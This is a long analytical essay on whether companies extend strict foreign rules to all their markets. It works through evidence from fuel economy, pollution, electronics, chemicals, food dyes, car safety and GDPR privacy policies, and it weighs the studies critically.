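The effect on carbon dioxide was larger in the United States than in Japan, because Japanese carmakers sold more of the affected models there and Americans drove each car about three and a half times as far. By these estimates, the total reduction in the two countries was 5.42 times the reduction in Japan alone. A fuller model, which allows rival carmakers to respond, lowers the ratio to 4.04. In that model, the reduction was 0.75 million tonnes a year in Japan and about three times as much, 2.27 million tonnes, in the United States.

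The results also support the idea that making separate versions of a product costs more when the versions have to diverge early. Models that a company built mainly in one place and shipped to both countries improved more in the United States than models built across several places. So did models whose Japanese and American versions had similar fuel economy before 2009. American carmakers, which sold very few cars in Japan, showed no sign of improving their shared models in response to the subsidy.

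The check using American carmakers is less reassuring than Ito and colleagues suggest. The subsidy should have had almost no effect on these companies, and they describe the result as statistically insignificant. But in the version with the most controls, the American companies' shared models became nearly 7 percent less efficient relative to their other models, and this estimate is more than twice its standard error. Something other than the subsidy may have affected cars sold in several countries differently from cars sold only at home. Allowing for such a difference makes the estimate for Japanese carmakers larger, so the problem doesn't overturn the finding, but it does make the size of the effect less certain.

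The finding that a third of the improvement carried over depends on the estimate for Japan, which is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from roughly zero to 57 percent. American fuel-economy standards also tightened from 2012. Ito and colleagues argue that these standards put little pressure on Japanese carmakers, but their evidence is from 2009. They partly deal with the problem by comparing models from the same manufacturers and allowing cars and trucks to follow separate trends.

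The largest limitation for forecasting is that this was a subsidy for better fuel economy, which American drivers also value because it saves them money. A rule that raises costs without giving buyers a benefit they notice would probably spread less.

### What the cross-country studies measured

Researchers have also looked for the California effect by comparing many governments. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the "California Effect" Operate across Borders?*, found that developing countries that export cars and car parts to places with strict emissions standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, found that pressure from export markets helps explain why countries adopt such standards.

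Both studies measured governments' laws, so they test Vogel's theory and the *de jure* Brussels Effect. They can't show what firms did before the law changed. If a country that exports cars to Europe adopted European limits in 2005, the data would look the same whether its carmakers had been selling the cleaner cars at home since 2000 or had sold dirtier ones there until the day the law took effect.

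In *Is There a "California Effect" in US Environmental Policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined whether industry spending on pollution control in other states moved with California's. They found that California had at best a minor influence. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because such spending mostly reflects rules for factories. A state that wants cleaner factories gains nothing from matching California's rules, whereas a country that exports cars can give its manufacturers a larger market for one design by matching the rules of the countries it sells to.

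### Factories

The US Congress restricted the states' power to regulate emissions from new cars because manufacturers wanted to make one product for the whole country, but it left most control of factory pollution to the states. A company can run factories in Ohio and California under different rules without redesigning anything it sells.

Where a product is made also affects what governments choose to regulate. When Massachusetts adopted California's car standards, its environment secretary, Susan Tierney, argued that they would protect jobs. If the state didn't cut pollution from cars, which companies made elsewhere, she said, it would have to make the same cuts in industries that employed people in Massachusetts.

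Some companies say they apply one standard to all their plants anyway. In *Do Corporate Global Environmental Standards Create or Destroy Market Value?*, Dowell, Hart and Yeung (2000) compared American multinationals that reported a single strict environmental standard worldwide with others that followed weaker local rules. The first group had much higher stock market values relative to their assets. Such a policy is therefore compatible with commercial success, but it may not have caused that success, since profitable companies can more easily afford high standards. The study also relies on the companies' accounts of their own policies.

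Studies of actual emissions are less encouraging. Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Exporting Pollution*, used data on where multinational firms emit carbon dioxide and found that firms from countries with strict environmental policies did more of their polluting in countries with weaker ones. These firms still emitted less in total when policies at home were strict, so the pollution they moved abroad offset only part of the reduction at home.

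Both findings can be true of the same company. It could install the same filters at every plant under its global standard and still put its dirtiest work in the country with the weakest rules. A forecaster who read only the company's policy would see levelling up, and would have to look at its emissions by country to see that pollution had moved.

Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, studied American plants after California capped greenhouse gas emissions and issued tradable permits. They found that firms' responses depended on their access to finance. Firms short of finance moved production and emissions to underused plants in other states, and their total emissions rose. Firms with easier access to finance didn't shift emissions, but they didn't reduce their total emissions either, so neither group extended California's limits to the rest of the country.

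Pollution can also move between companies. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) studied the effects of a tighter limit on airborne lead that the United States adopted in 2009. Lead pollution fell near American battery-recycling plants, but exports of used batteries to Mexico increased and Mexican plants recycled more. Babies born close to those plants had worse health at birth than babies born slightly farther away. This kind of shift can happen even if every multinational treats all its own sites the same, so a study of one company's plants would miss it.

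### Forecasting from cars and from plants

A forecaster should first ask whether the strict rule changes something that the firm also sells or uses in other markets. When a company designs one car model for two countries, a change made for one can reach the other. But a company that installs a filter on a factory chimney in California has to buy another to cut emissions from its factory in Texas. For rules on individual sites, a sensible starting assumption is that the firm will meet the strict rule only where it applies, though the forecaster should also consider whether the firm will move the regulated activity. A company's promise of one global standard is a reason to adjust that forecast, but emissions at each site are better evidence of what it did.

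A shared design makes levelling up possible, but the American record gives little reason to expect it to happen quickly. For years, carmakers built separate versions for the stricter and looser standards when the difference was equipment that cost about $120 a car. They were more willing to level up when the requirement was cheap, when the two standards were close or when other states were about to copy the stricter one. As the Japanese study shows, a firm may also carry over only part of an improvement. A forecast that allows only "level up" or "split" would miss that outcome.

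Whether a prediction of levelling up comes true depends as much on its deadline and the law elsewhere as on the firm's costs. A prediction in 1990 that carmakers would soon sell cars in Texas that met California's new low-emission standards would mostly have failed by 1995. It would have come true by 2001, through a bargain to keep California's full programme out of other states. By 2017 it was normal to sell the same car in both states, but federal law now required much the same emissions limits in Texas, so selling it there was no longer levelling up.

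## The record on chemicals, food and other product safety rules

After the EU restricted lead in electronics, manufacturers removed it from products they sold worldwide. Food companies that had dropped synthetic dyes in Europe kept using them in the United States for more than a decade. Companies in both industries were already making a compliant version, and whether they sold it everywhere depended largely on the cost of making a second version, which is much higher for a circuit board than for a breakfast cereal.

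### Lead in electronics

From July 2006, the EU's directive on the Restriction of Hazardous Substances (RoHS) limited six substances in most electrical goods sold in the EU. Lead could make up no more than 0.1 percent of the weight of any single material in a product. The standard solder for circuit boards at the time was more than a third lead.

The usual replacement, an alloy of tin, silver and copper, melts at about 217°C, compared with 183°C for the old solder, so a factory that switched had to run its ovens hotter and buy components that could withstand the heat. If it also kept a leaded line for other markets, it needed separate solder, separate stocks of parts and records of which boards were leaded, because a few leaded parts could make a European shipment illegal.

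Suppliers made it even harder to sell different versions in different markets. Electronics firms buy most of their chips and connectors from companies that serve the whole industry, and many of these suppliers stopped offering the old parts once their biggest customers wanted lead-free ones. This affected even makers of military and aerospace electronics, whose equipment RoHS did not cover. Many of them wanted to keep using leaded solder, which had decades of reliability data behind it, but had trouble finding components to go with it.

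California also limited lead and three other metals in many devices with screens from January 2007, and China began to require disclosure of the six substances that March. A lead-free television on sale in 2008 is therefore possible evidence of levelling up if it was sold in Texas, but not if it was sold in California, where state law already limited lead.

### The iPhone's port

A 2022 EU directive requires phones and several other portable devices to charge through a USB-C port if they go on sale in the EU after 28 December 2024. Apple put USB-C on the iPhone 15 worldwide in September 2023, fifteen months early. Ito and colleagues cite this as an example of a company changing a product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

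The cost of a second version is probably only part of the explanation. Apple does make different iPhones for different countries. Since 2022, its American models have had no SIM card tray, while models for most other countries have kept one. Two charging ports would have been more trouble, since each needs its own cables, accessories and testing. But Apple had been moving its laptops and tablets to USB-C for years, and many iPhone owners elsewhere already had USB-C cables. The directive may mainly have brought forward a change that Apple would have made anyway.

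When the deadline arrived, Apple stopped selling its older iPhone 14 and iPhone SE in the EU because they still had the Lightning port, but it kept selling them elsewhere until February 2025. Redesigning phones near the end of their life would have cost more than the remaining European sales were worth.

The directive also entitles customers to buy a device without a charger. In October 2025 Apple released a MacBook Pro with no charger in the box in Europe, but still included one in the United States. Under the same directive, Apple therefore levelled up on the port of its new iPhones, withheld older iPhones from Europe and varied by region whether a laptop came with a charger.

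### REACH

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, has been in force since 2007. Ito and colleagues write in the introduction to a study of fuel economy that it has become a de facto global standard. Siegmann and Anderljung, relying on earlier literature, list it among the prominent examples of the Brussels Effect. Neither work tests this or compares what is in a product sold in Europe with what is in the same product sold elsewhere.

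REACH imposes several kinds of duty, and most of them don't require a company to change what it sells:

- **Registration.** A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must submit safety data. The chemical stays the same.
- **Information.** A company must tell its business customers if an article contains more than 0.1 percent of a "substance of very high concern". It may respond by questioning suppliers all over the world, which changes its records.
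- **Authorisation.** After a set date, companies need permission to use certain substances in the EU. They can still use them in a factory elsewhere and import the finished article.
- **Restriction.** The EU bans or limits a substance in particular uses, often including imported goods. To comply, companies may have to change a product's composition.

A manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that it follows REACH worldwide after changing only its paperwork. Only restrictions allow a clear test of levelling up. A laboratory could buy the same toy in Germany and in a country without the limit, before and after the restriction took effect, and measure the restricted substance in each. Bradford's point that making chemicals separately for different markets gives up economies of scale is a reason to expect the two toys to match, but the measurement is still needed.

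Siegmann and Anderljung's example from Australia has a similar weakness. They count Australian winemakers as a case of the *de facto* effect because the winemakers chose to meet EU rules that were stricter than Australia's. But this was levelling up only if they also followed the EU rules for the wine they sold at home. European manufacturers can also use different standards for home and export, since EU product safety rules, by Siegmann and Anderljung's account, cover imports but not exports.

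### One brand, several recipes

Food companies vary their recipes even between EU countries, which share most of their food safety law. Nes, Antonioli and colleagues (2023), in *EU-wide comparison of the characteristics and presentation of branded food products (2021)*, compared the ingredients, nutrition information and front-of-pack design of 124 branded foods in 26 countries. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which had already surveyed 128 products in 19 countries in 2018 and 2019. yumda's *Branded food products often different in EU countries* gives that earlier survey's figure for products whose packaging made the differences clear.

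| Share of products | 2018/19, 19 countries | 2021, same 19 countries | 2021, 26 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different composition, identical front of pack | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Different composition, similar front of pack | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Different composition, different front of pack | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| Same or nearly the same composition | 42% | 48% | 40% |

More than half of the products had a different composition in at least one country. This share overstates how often any two countries get different versions, because a product counts as different even if only one country's version differs, and adding seven countries raised the share. Three products were the same everywhere except Ireland. A second version can't be very expensive for a company that makes one for a country of about five million people, though the company may have sold the Irish recipe in Britain too.

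Food factories work in batches, so they can clean the line after one recipe and start another, and the packs usually need a different language for each country anyway. Nes and colleagues asked companies with differing products for their reasons. Consumer tastes were mentioned by 56 percent, production factors such as the price and availability of ingredients also by 56 percent, and national regulations by 52 percent. Most companies gave no estimate of how a common recipe would affect their business. Of those that did, 78 percent expected costs, prices and profits to change by less than 5 percent or not at all. With effects this small, local tastes or a cheaper local ingredient could easily be reason enough to vary the recipe.

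Eastern European consumers had complained that they were getting inferior food, including fish fingers with hardly any fish. The survey found no consistent divide between regions, and a different recipe isn't necessarily a worse one. But Nes, Ciaian and Di Marcantonio (2020) used the earlier survey in *Economic determinants of differences in the composition of seemingly identical branded food* and found that two countries were more likely to get different versions of a product if their incomes were further apart. Both findings can be true because products can differ between rich and poor countries without differing consistently between east and west.

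Since May 2022, EU countries have had to apply a rule against misleading "dual quality" marketing. A company may not present a product as identical to one sold in another EU country if its composition is significantly different, unless it has a legitimate reason. The rule lets companies keep two recipes and change the packaging instead, and many preferred to do that. Among companies that had acted or planned to, 67 percent mentioned changing the presentation and 47 percent harmonising recipes.

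### Food dyes

The EU allows most of the synthetic dyes that American food companies use, but since 2010 it has required food containing any of six dyes, including Red 40, Yellow 5 and Yellow 6, to carry a warning about children's activity and attention. Many companies changed their European recipes to avoid the warning and kept their American ones. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asked companies to switch to natural ingredients "as they already do in Europe and Canada", according to *HHS, FDA Offer Timeline for Phasing Out Petroleum-Based Food Dyes* (Brown, 2025). Canada permits these dyes too, so companies must have had other reasons for using natural colours there.

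Food companies began to change their American recipes on a large scale only when pressure came from within the United States. The FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in January 2025 and gave companies two years to remove it. In April it asked them to voluntarily stop using six other dyes, and the FDA's *Tracking Food Industry Pledges to Remove Petroleum Based Food Dyes* now gives the end of 2027 as the target. California barred the same six dyes from school food, West Virginia passed a ban on seven dyes in all food from 2028, and Texas ordered a warning label on food containing any of 44 ingredients.

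Companies then had to decide whether to make separate products for these states. An interviewee told Michigan Public (2025) that national brands can't manage different recipes or packages for different states. This is probably too strong, but varying products by state is certainly harder than varying them by country. A cereal company can use the same English-language box throughout the United States, and one warehouse may supply shops in several states. Star Tribune's *The last bite* reports that companies saw an economic case for setting their own national standard.

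Courts blocked the two broadest state laws. In December 2025 a federal judge stopped West Virginia from enforcing its statewide ban, finding that the law did not make clear what it prohibited, as Schulz reports. In February 2026 another federal court blocked the Texas warning label at the request of four trade associations, according to Covington's *Court Enjoins Texas SB 25 Food Label Warning Requirement* (2026). Many companies kept removing the dyes anyway. Nestlé USA announced in June 2026 that it had finished, and Campbell's did so in August, according to BakeryandSnacks' *FDA tracks progress as brands ditch artificial colors* (2026). This suggests that the state laws weren't the only reason for the change, but it doesn't prove that they were unimportant, because both injunctions were temporary and the companies had made their plans before them.

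Consumer demand is probably a second reason. In a survey cited by BakeryandSnacks, 67 percent of Americans said they were concerned about synthetic colours. WK Kellogg now prints "No artificial colors, same great taste" on its new packs, and Utz has put a similar claim on crisps that never contained the dyes. *How the shift away from artificial dyes is impacting food sales* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes a report from the confectioners' trade association and the research institute RTI, which found that sales of naturally coloured products had grown faster than sales of dyed ones. This doesn't show that the colouring caused the faster growth, since the products may differ in other ways.

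The American switch to natural colours could also raise demand for them by up to 500 percent and strain supplies, Hyslop (2026) reports in *Big Food’s colour promises are colliding with supply chain reality*. Mars planned to launch its dye-free M&M's with two colours missing, according to McGreevy (2026), in *M&M's set August launch for dye-free candies, with 2 colors absent*.

The FDA tracker lists 12 of its 32 entries as complete, but "complete" doesn't always mean a company has stopped using the dyes. Mars promised only to offer some options without them. PepsiCo's completed entry is for new, colourless Cheetos and Doritos, which it planned to sell alongside the dyed originals, according to The Food Institute's *The Latest in the War on Food Dyes*. Some companies also have different plans for different types of customer. General Mills, for instance, set a deadline of summer 2026 for school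 food and the end of 2027 for everything it sells in American shops.

Several of the largest pledges, including those from Nestlé and Mondelēz, cover only products for the United States, so the companies can keep using the dyes elsewhere. The pledges also may not last. The consumer group CSPI points out that Mars promised in 2016 to remove synthetic dyes from all its products and later backed out.

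### Small states and strict labels

Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on food with genetically modified ingredients, and researchers at the University of Illinois have studied how food manufacturers responded. Most firms made one labelled version and sold it nationwide, even though Vermont has very few customers. Some stopped selling in Vermont until they had changed their production. The label cost little to print, whereas keeping unlabelled stock out of Vermont would have required separate distribution.

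When Illinois required allergen labels for sesame in 2019, some firms ignored the law because the penalties were so small. California's ban on four additives takes full effect in 2027. AlphaGalileo's *Study explores how food manufacturers respond to state regulations* reports that researchers expect most firms to reformulate, because the state is too big to leave and separate production and distribution would be complicated. The researchers also asked several manufacturers how they were responding to state laws and found that their model explained the firms' strategies well. The study is useful for listing a firm's options, but it covers too few laws and manufacturers to show how often firms choose each one.

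A labelling rule can also push firms to change the product. The Vermont label stated a fact that many shoppers ignored, so firms could print it everywhere without losing many sales. A warning about children's behaviour is much worse for business, which explains why companies in Europe preferred to replace the dyes. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a company would be willing to show the required wording to all its customers.

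### Shampoo and sunscreen

Cosmetics companies also make their products in batches and often vary their formulas by country. In 2011 the Campaign for Safe Cosmetics, an American advocacy group, reported that Johnson & Johnson's baby shampoo contained quaternium-15, a preservative that releases formaldehyde, in the United States, Canada and China but not in Britain, Sweden or Japan. EU law did not ban the preservative at the time, so the company evidently found it practical to sell two formulas even where the law did not require it.

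After the report, Johnson & Johnson promised to remove such preservatives from its baby products worldwide and announced a reformulated shampoo in early 2014. The company already knew how to make the shampoo without quaternium-15, so the publicity only had to make it embarrassing to keep selling different versions.

A company may be unable to sell the same sunscreen formula everywhere. The EU regulates sunscreens as cosmetics, while the United States regulates them as drugs. For more than two decades, American regulators did not approve several ultraviolet filters common in Europe. A European brand that used them had to make a different sunscreen for Americans, even if a single formula would have saved money. The EU is often stricter on cosmetic ingredients, but a forecaster still has to check the particular ingredient.

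### Cars with fewer airbags

In October 2016, safety testers crashed a 2015 Nissan Tsuru head-on into a 2016 Nissan Versa. Nissan built both cars in Mexico, but it sold the Tsuru there and this Versa in the United States. The cars met with half of their fronts overlapping, at a combined speed of 80 miles (129 kilometres) an hour, according to Latin NCAP's *Nissan Finally Take Zero Star Tsuru Out Of Production Following NCAP Campaign*. The Tsuru had no airbags, and its structure collapsed into the driver's space. Latin NCAP, which tests cars for Latin America and the Caribbean, judged that the crash would probably have killed the driver. The Versa performed well, according to *Crash test* by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American insurers' group that took part in the test.

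The test compared two different models, the Tsuru and the Versa, rather than two versions of one car. The Tsuru was essentially an early-1990s Nissan Sentra that the company had never stopped making. It cost $7,500, compared with $12,000 for the Versa, according to Fox News' *Crash test illustrates USA vs Mexico safety standards*. Nissan had paid for the Tsuru's design and tooling long before, so keeping a second, weaker car on sale cost it very little. The profit comparison set out earlier treats a second version as an added expense, but here levelling up would have meant giving up an old product that still sold well.

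The Chevrolet Spark is a better example of one model in two versions. KPBS (2016) reported that the 2017 Spark had ten airbags in the United States, while a version on sale in Mexico had none and scored zero stars in a crash test. A carmaker can design one body with room for airbags and leave them out at a later stage for countries that don't require them, whereas a weaker body needs different parts or materials from the start.

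Car buyers can check the number of airbags on a specification sheet, but they can't see how the car's body will perform in a crash, and a manufacturer's assurance may be unreliable. Nissan told Latin NCAP that the March and Versa it built in Mexico were the same as the Brazilian cars that had earned four stars for adult protection in 2015. When Latin NCAP tested the Mexican cars, both only narrowly reached three stars.

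Independent tests can make hidden differences public, but companies may respond slowly. Nissan announced the end of the Tsuru just before the 2016 crash test, three years after the car's first zero-star rating. Global NCAP, the testers' international body, said in a statement in The Auto Channel (2016) that Nissan planned to keep selling the car until the following May and would sell at least 15,000 more by then. Global NCAP also linked the Tsuru to more than 4,000 deaths on Mexican roads between 2007 and 2012. That figure counts deaths in crashes involving a very common car, and a safer model would not have prevented all of them.

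Most differences between recipes never become a scandal, so scandal may matter less in ordinary cases than the Tsuru and the baby shampoo suggest. Of the food companies that told Nes and colleagues why they had acted on differing products, 47 percent mentioned stronger consumer law and only 7 percent mentioned negative publicity. However, companies may have been reluctant to admit that publicity influenced them, and the survey had only 24 replies from companies whose products differed.

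### How writers choose the famous cases

RoHS, REACH and the iPhone appear in many accounts of the Brussels Effect because writers looked for examples among rules that had spread. If companies obey a rule only in Europe, nobody has much reason to write about its global influence. Suppose that companies level up to 10 of 100 strict rules and writers describe only those 10. Their readers would think that levelling up was almost certain. Bradford did discuss failures such as DVD region codes, but a few counterexamples can't show how often companies don't level up.

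The examples of splitting have the opposite bias. The Joint Research Centre included many products because consumers or national authorities had complained that versions differed, so Nes and colleagues warn that their figures may overstate how common splitting is. The crash testers chose two of Nissan's cheapest cars to show how far apart safety standards were. Counting the well-known successes and scandals therefore won't reveal how often firms level up.

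Ito and colleagues come closest to avoiding the problem, because they did not select Japanese carmakers' models by whether they had improved. They found similar results in Germany and India. They also found no significant change in the other features they checked on the American cars, so the improvement that carried over was the one Japan had subsidised. In 2026 they knew of no earlier study with a formal economic framework for measuring the effect. But they studied a single policy, and they chose cars partly because they expected such spillovers to be especially important in that industry. Their estimate that a third of the improvement reached the United States may be too high for products that are easier to make in several versions.

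Researchers could draw a fairer sample by starting with the rules. They could list every EU limit on product composition that took effect in a given year, choose the affected brands before looking at what the companies had done, and buy each product in the EU and in several countries without the limit. Nes and colleagues collected 1,757 national samples for their 124 products, which shows that comparing labels on this scale is practical. Labels would be enough for food dyes, but researchers would need laboratory tests for lead in a toy and crash tests for the strength of a car.

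Until someone does this, how a company makes a product is a better starting point for predicting whether it will level up than the number of famous examples. I expect companies to level up when a restricted substance is in a part that a whole industry buys from the same suppliers, and to sell different versions in different markets when a factory can change the ingredient between batches.

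## The record on data privacy

Most American websites that gave Europeans new privacy rights in 2018 did not give them to Americans. A company can vary such a right by country even more cheaply than a food factory can vary a recipe, because it only needs a sentence in its privacy policy saying who has the right. Changes to how websites worked, such as how many outside companies they contacted when a page loaded, spread a little further, but the effect was small and partly temporary.

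### What the GDPR requires and whom it binds

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for collecting or using personal data, such as the person's consent or carrying out a contract with them. Consent counts only if people give it freely, by a clear action and for a stated purpose, and they must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. People can ask for a copy of their data, demand corrections, have data deleted once the organisation no longer needs it, and take their data to a competing service. The organisation has to explain these rights in its privacy policy and should collect no more data than it needs.

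The GDPR kept the general approach of the EU's 1995 directive but tightened the rules and raised the penalties. Maximum fines had ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022). The new maximum is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR binds businesses outside the EU that target people in the EU, including by monitoring their behaviour. It also binds businesses in the EU, even when they deal with users abroad. A French website that deletes a Brazilian's data on request is therefore obeying EU law, so a test of levelling up has to look at businesses outside the EU.

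Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its Irish subsidiary, which the GDPR binds, to an American company, as Frankenreiter notes. Some commentators think it did so mainly to stop European regulators from acting over its treatment of these users. That same spring, Facebook announced new privacy protections for all its users worldwide. An Australian might then have seen the same settings as a German, but the Australian's rights rested on Facebook's own policy rather than on EU law. Any GDPR-style rights the moved users kept were therefore voluntary levelling up, which Facebook could later withdraw.

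The GDPR's reach is less clear for an American company with a European branch, because the law can cover data the company handles elsewhere if the work is connected to the branch's activities. Frankenreiter thinks the EU's Court of Justice would be unlikely to apply the law when the customer, the headquarters and the business units involved are all outside the EU.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

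Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites every week, where possible, from November 2017 to October 2019. He classed 357 of them as US sites because they were popular in the United States and had operators outside the EU, and he collected the version that Americans saw. Between April and July 2018, 178 of these sites revised their policies so that at least a tenth of the text was new. Only 20 had made changes that large between November and February. The GDPR had clearly affected what Americans read, although 133 sites added nothing.

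He then looked at what companies promised in 150 US policies, which researchers had coded by hand for nine GDPR requirements. Seven were rights that a customer could use against the company, and two concerned the legal basis for collecting data. In October 2018, 52 of the 150 policies promised European visitors more than half of the nine requirements. Only 10, or 6.7 percent, promised Americans as much. On average, the policies promised Europeans 3.0 of the requirements and Americans 1.2.

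In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) reached a seemingly opposite result. They also coded policies by hand, comparing those on firms' US-facing and EU-facing websites, and found that 75 percent of firms used the same policy for both. NYU Law's interview with the two researchers, *Catching Spills*, gives the number of firms as 177.

The two headline figures differ partly because they measure different things. One counts firms that treat Europeans and Americans the same, even if they give neither group any rights, and the other counts firms that promise Americans most of what the GDPR requires. Frankenreiter found that 58 of the 150 US sites promised Europeans more than Americans. The other 92, or 61 percent, promised both groups the same, which was often very little. That share is much closer to 75 percent.

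The samples also differ. Many popular American sites have few European customers and may never have tried to comply with the GDPR, whereas Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied firms with websites for both markets. Frankenreiter made a similar comparison for 67 services with separate US and EU policies and found that 33 had added more new text to the EU policy, by at least five percentage points. But firms like these are probably more likely than others to treat the two markets differently, because a company with a separate European website has already paid part of the cost of a second version.

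Setting the possible measures side by side shows how much the choice matters. The middle three percentages follow from Frankenreiter's counts.

| What counts as levelling up | Sites or firms | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy for Europeans and Americans | 177 firms | 75% | Marotta-Wurgler and Davis |
| Same promises to both, including none | 150 US sites | 61% | Frankenreiter |
| EU policy did not gain clearly more new text | 67 services with two policies | 51% | Frankenreiter |
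| Most GDPR items promised to Americans | 52 US sites that promised them to Europeans | 19% | Frankenreiter |
| Most GDPR items promised to Americans | 150 US sites | 7% | Frankenreiter |

The 19 percent figure is probably the best guide to how often these sites levelled up. It leaves out sites that did little for Europeans either, and it isn't inflated by shared policies that gave Europeans and Americans different rights. But it misses partial levelling up. Between April and October 2018, 44 of the 150 sites improved what they promised Americans, if only slightly, and 10 promised them less.

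Anyone repeating the comparison today would have to account for California's privacy act and the similar laws that have since taken effect in other states.

### One document, two sets of rights

A company can show everyone the same privacy policy and still give more rights to Europeans. Pinterest's US policy from around May 2018 listed options to see personal data, correct or delete it, object to its use, send it to another organisation and complain to a regulator. The policy introduced this list with the words "If you're an EEA user, you can". (The EEA, or European Economic Area, is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.)

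Airbnb later decided to offer full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions." If it used one document for everyone throughout, a researcher counting shared documents would have missed this change too.

Measuring how much text a company adds to its privacy policy can overstate the change for Americans, since a long new passage may be about European rights. Frankenreiter found that many US sites had rewritten much of their text without giving Americans more protection. All the privacy professionals he asked dismissed the idea that a company might reserve rights for Europeans in its policy but grant them to other people anyway.

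So the 75 percent figure doesn't show that three-quarters of firms gave Americans European rights. NYU Law describes these firms as giving up the possible benefits of a laxer American policy, but a firm could keep those benefits by using Pinterest's wording in a shared policy. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis gave other evidence in the interview that protections spread. They said many firms had revised their US-facing policies, for example to let users request copies of their data, and that requirements were more likely to spread if they were cheap to meet.

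It therefore helps to search the privacy policy of an online service, including an AI chatbot, for phrases such as "if you live in" and "where applicable law provides", and to check where the policy describes the company's own conduct. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, Brackin (2026) examined the policies of 123 major companies for practices described specifically only in a section for one region. For example, a policy might state plainly in its section for California residents that the company sells personal data, but use vaguer language in the general section. Brackin found possible cases at 77 companies, or at 54 on a more conservative count.

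California requires companies to disclose such practices but doesn't require a separate California section, so companies choose the layout. If people elsewhere skip that section, a company can publish one document for everyone while in effect informing only Californians. Brackin presents the study as exploratory. It did not use a random sample of companies or test whether readers skip sections about other places.

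### Which companies extended the rights

Until 22 May 2018, three days before the GDPR took effect, Amazon gave essentially the same privacy information on its American, British and German sites. It then rewrote only its European policies. The new text suggests that Amazon stopped tracking emails in Europe and stopped using the location of customers who visited its site on a phone. A company that uses one policy in many countries may therefore do so only because no law has yet given it a reason to use different ones, so its current practice is weak evidence that it will continue.

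Google and Facebook, the usual examples of levelling up, changed their privacy policies more than most sites did. More than 75 percent of the text in their policies was new by July 2018, and only 66 of the 357 US sites changed theirs as much. According to Frankenreiter, four of the five largest online services chose to apply the GDPR worldwide, so someone who followed only the biggest companies would have seen nearly all of them level up.

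Frankenreiter compared the 70 hand-coded US sites that had strengthened their privacy policies for at least some users, and found that larger sites were more likely to give Europeans and Americans the same protection. The share of a site's visitors who came from the EU made no clear difference. The cost-based explanation of levelling up predicts neither result.

Dating and adult sites stood out most for treating EU and non-EU visitors alike. In his model, a dating site with 22 million monthly visitors, a tenth of them from the EU, had about an 81 percent chance of doing so, compared with about 24 percent for an online shop with the same audience. These figures are rough because the sample was small, but they suggest that customers' wish for privacy mattered more than the cost of a second version.

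Marotta-Wurgler and Davis interpret their results differently, as consistent with firms levelling up because following different standards in different parts of the same company is costly. The strongest predictor in their study was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that compliance staff in a European office may pass on their expertise, and their sense that the GDPR matters, to colleagues in the United States. This is compatible with the other study's finding that the share of European visitors made no difference, because a website can attract many Europeans without employing anyone in Europe.

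The law may explain part of the link, since a European branch can bring some of a company's work outside Europe under the GDPR. A cautious lawyer might then apply the rules more widely than necessary. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis tested the related idea that firms feared a penalty if their American policy ended up applying to an EU resident, but their findings did not support it.

### Trackers and the companies that supply them

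Web pages often load material from many outside companies, such as advertisements, videos and tools that count visitors. Each company can then learn something about the visitor, and some store a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. Anyone can record these connections, so they provide evidence of what a website does, beyond what it promises.

Peukert and colleagues recorded the connections of 110,706 websites to outside domains for a year before the GDPR took effect and six months afterwards. They sorted the sites by the owner's location and the likely audience, and estimated how far the number of outside domains fell as soon as the law applied.

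| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Peukert and colleagues emphasise the last row because these sites cut their connections although the GDPR did not bind them. Such a site contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2 percent fall is only about a third of one domain. The fall was also brief, and by November 2018 these sites were contacting far more outside domains than just before the law took effect. The number of outside domains that set cookies also returned to its earlier level, then fell again after October. That later fall came soon after Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked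 many tracking cookies, so the GDPR may have had little to do with it.

For a study of multinational firms, the third row may be more informative. A site outside the EU that attracts Europeans has to choose between one version for everyone and a separate version for Europeans, a choice that doesn't arise for a site with no European audience. The computers that recorded the connections were in California, so these sites had reduced their outside connections even on pages they sent to a visitor who appeared to be American. Peukert and colleagues also checked data from a browser add-on and found reductions for users in both the United States and the EU.

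The study does not firmly attribute the change to the GDPR, because the law affected so much of the internet that it left no clear group of unaffected sites for comparison. The timing supports a link to the law, as does a drop of about 6 percent afterwards in requests to suppliers that had disclosed collecting personal data.

Website owners covered by the GDPR had good reason to drop suppliers, because an owner may share legal responsibility for what a supplier does with visitors' data, even if the owner can't control it. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes a 2019 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held a website jointly responsible with Facebook for data that the site's "Like" button collected. Owners of American sites with no European visitors didn't face this risk. Peukert and colleagues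 suggest that some of them had other reasons to drop suppliers, such as wanting to avoid running two versions, expecting their own governments to copy the GDPR or hoping to enter the EU market later.

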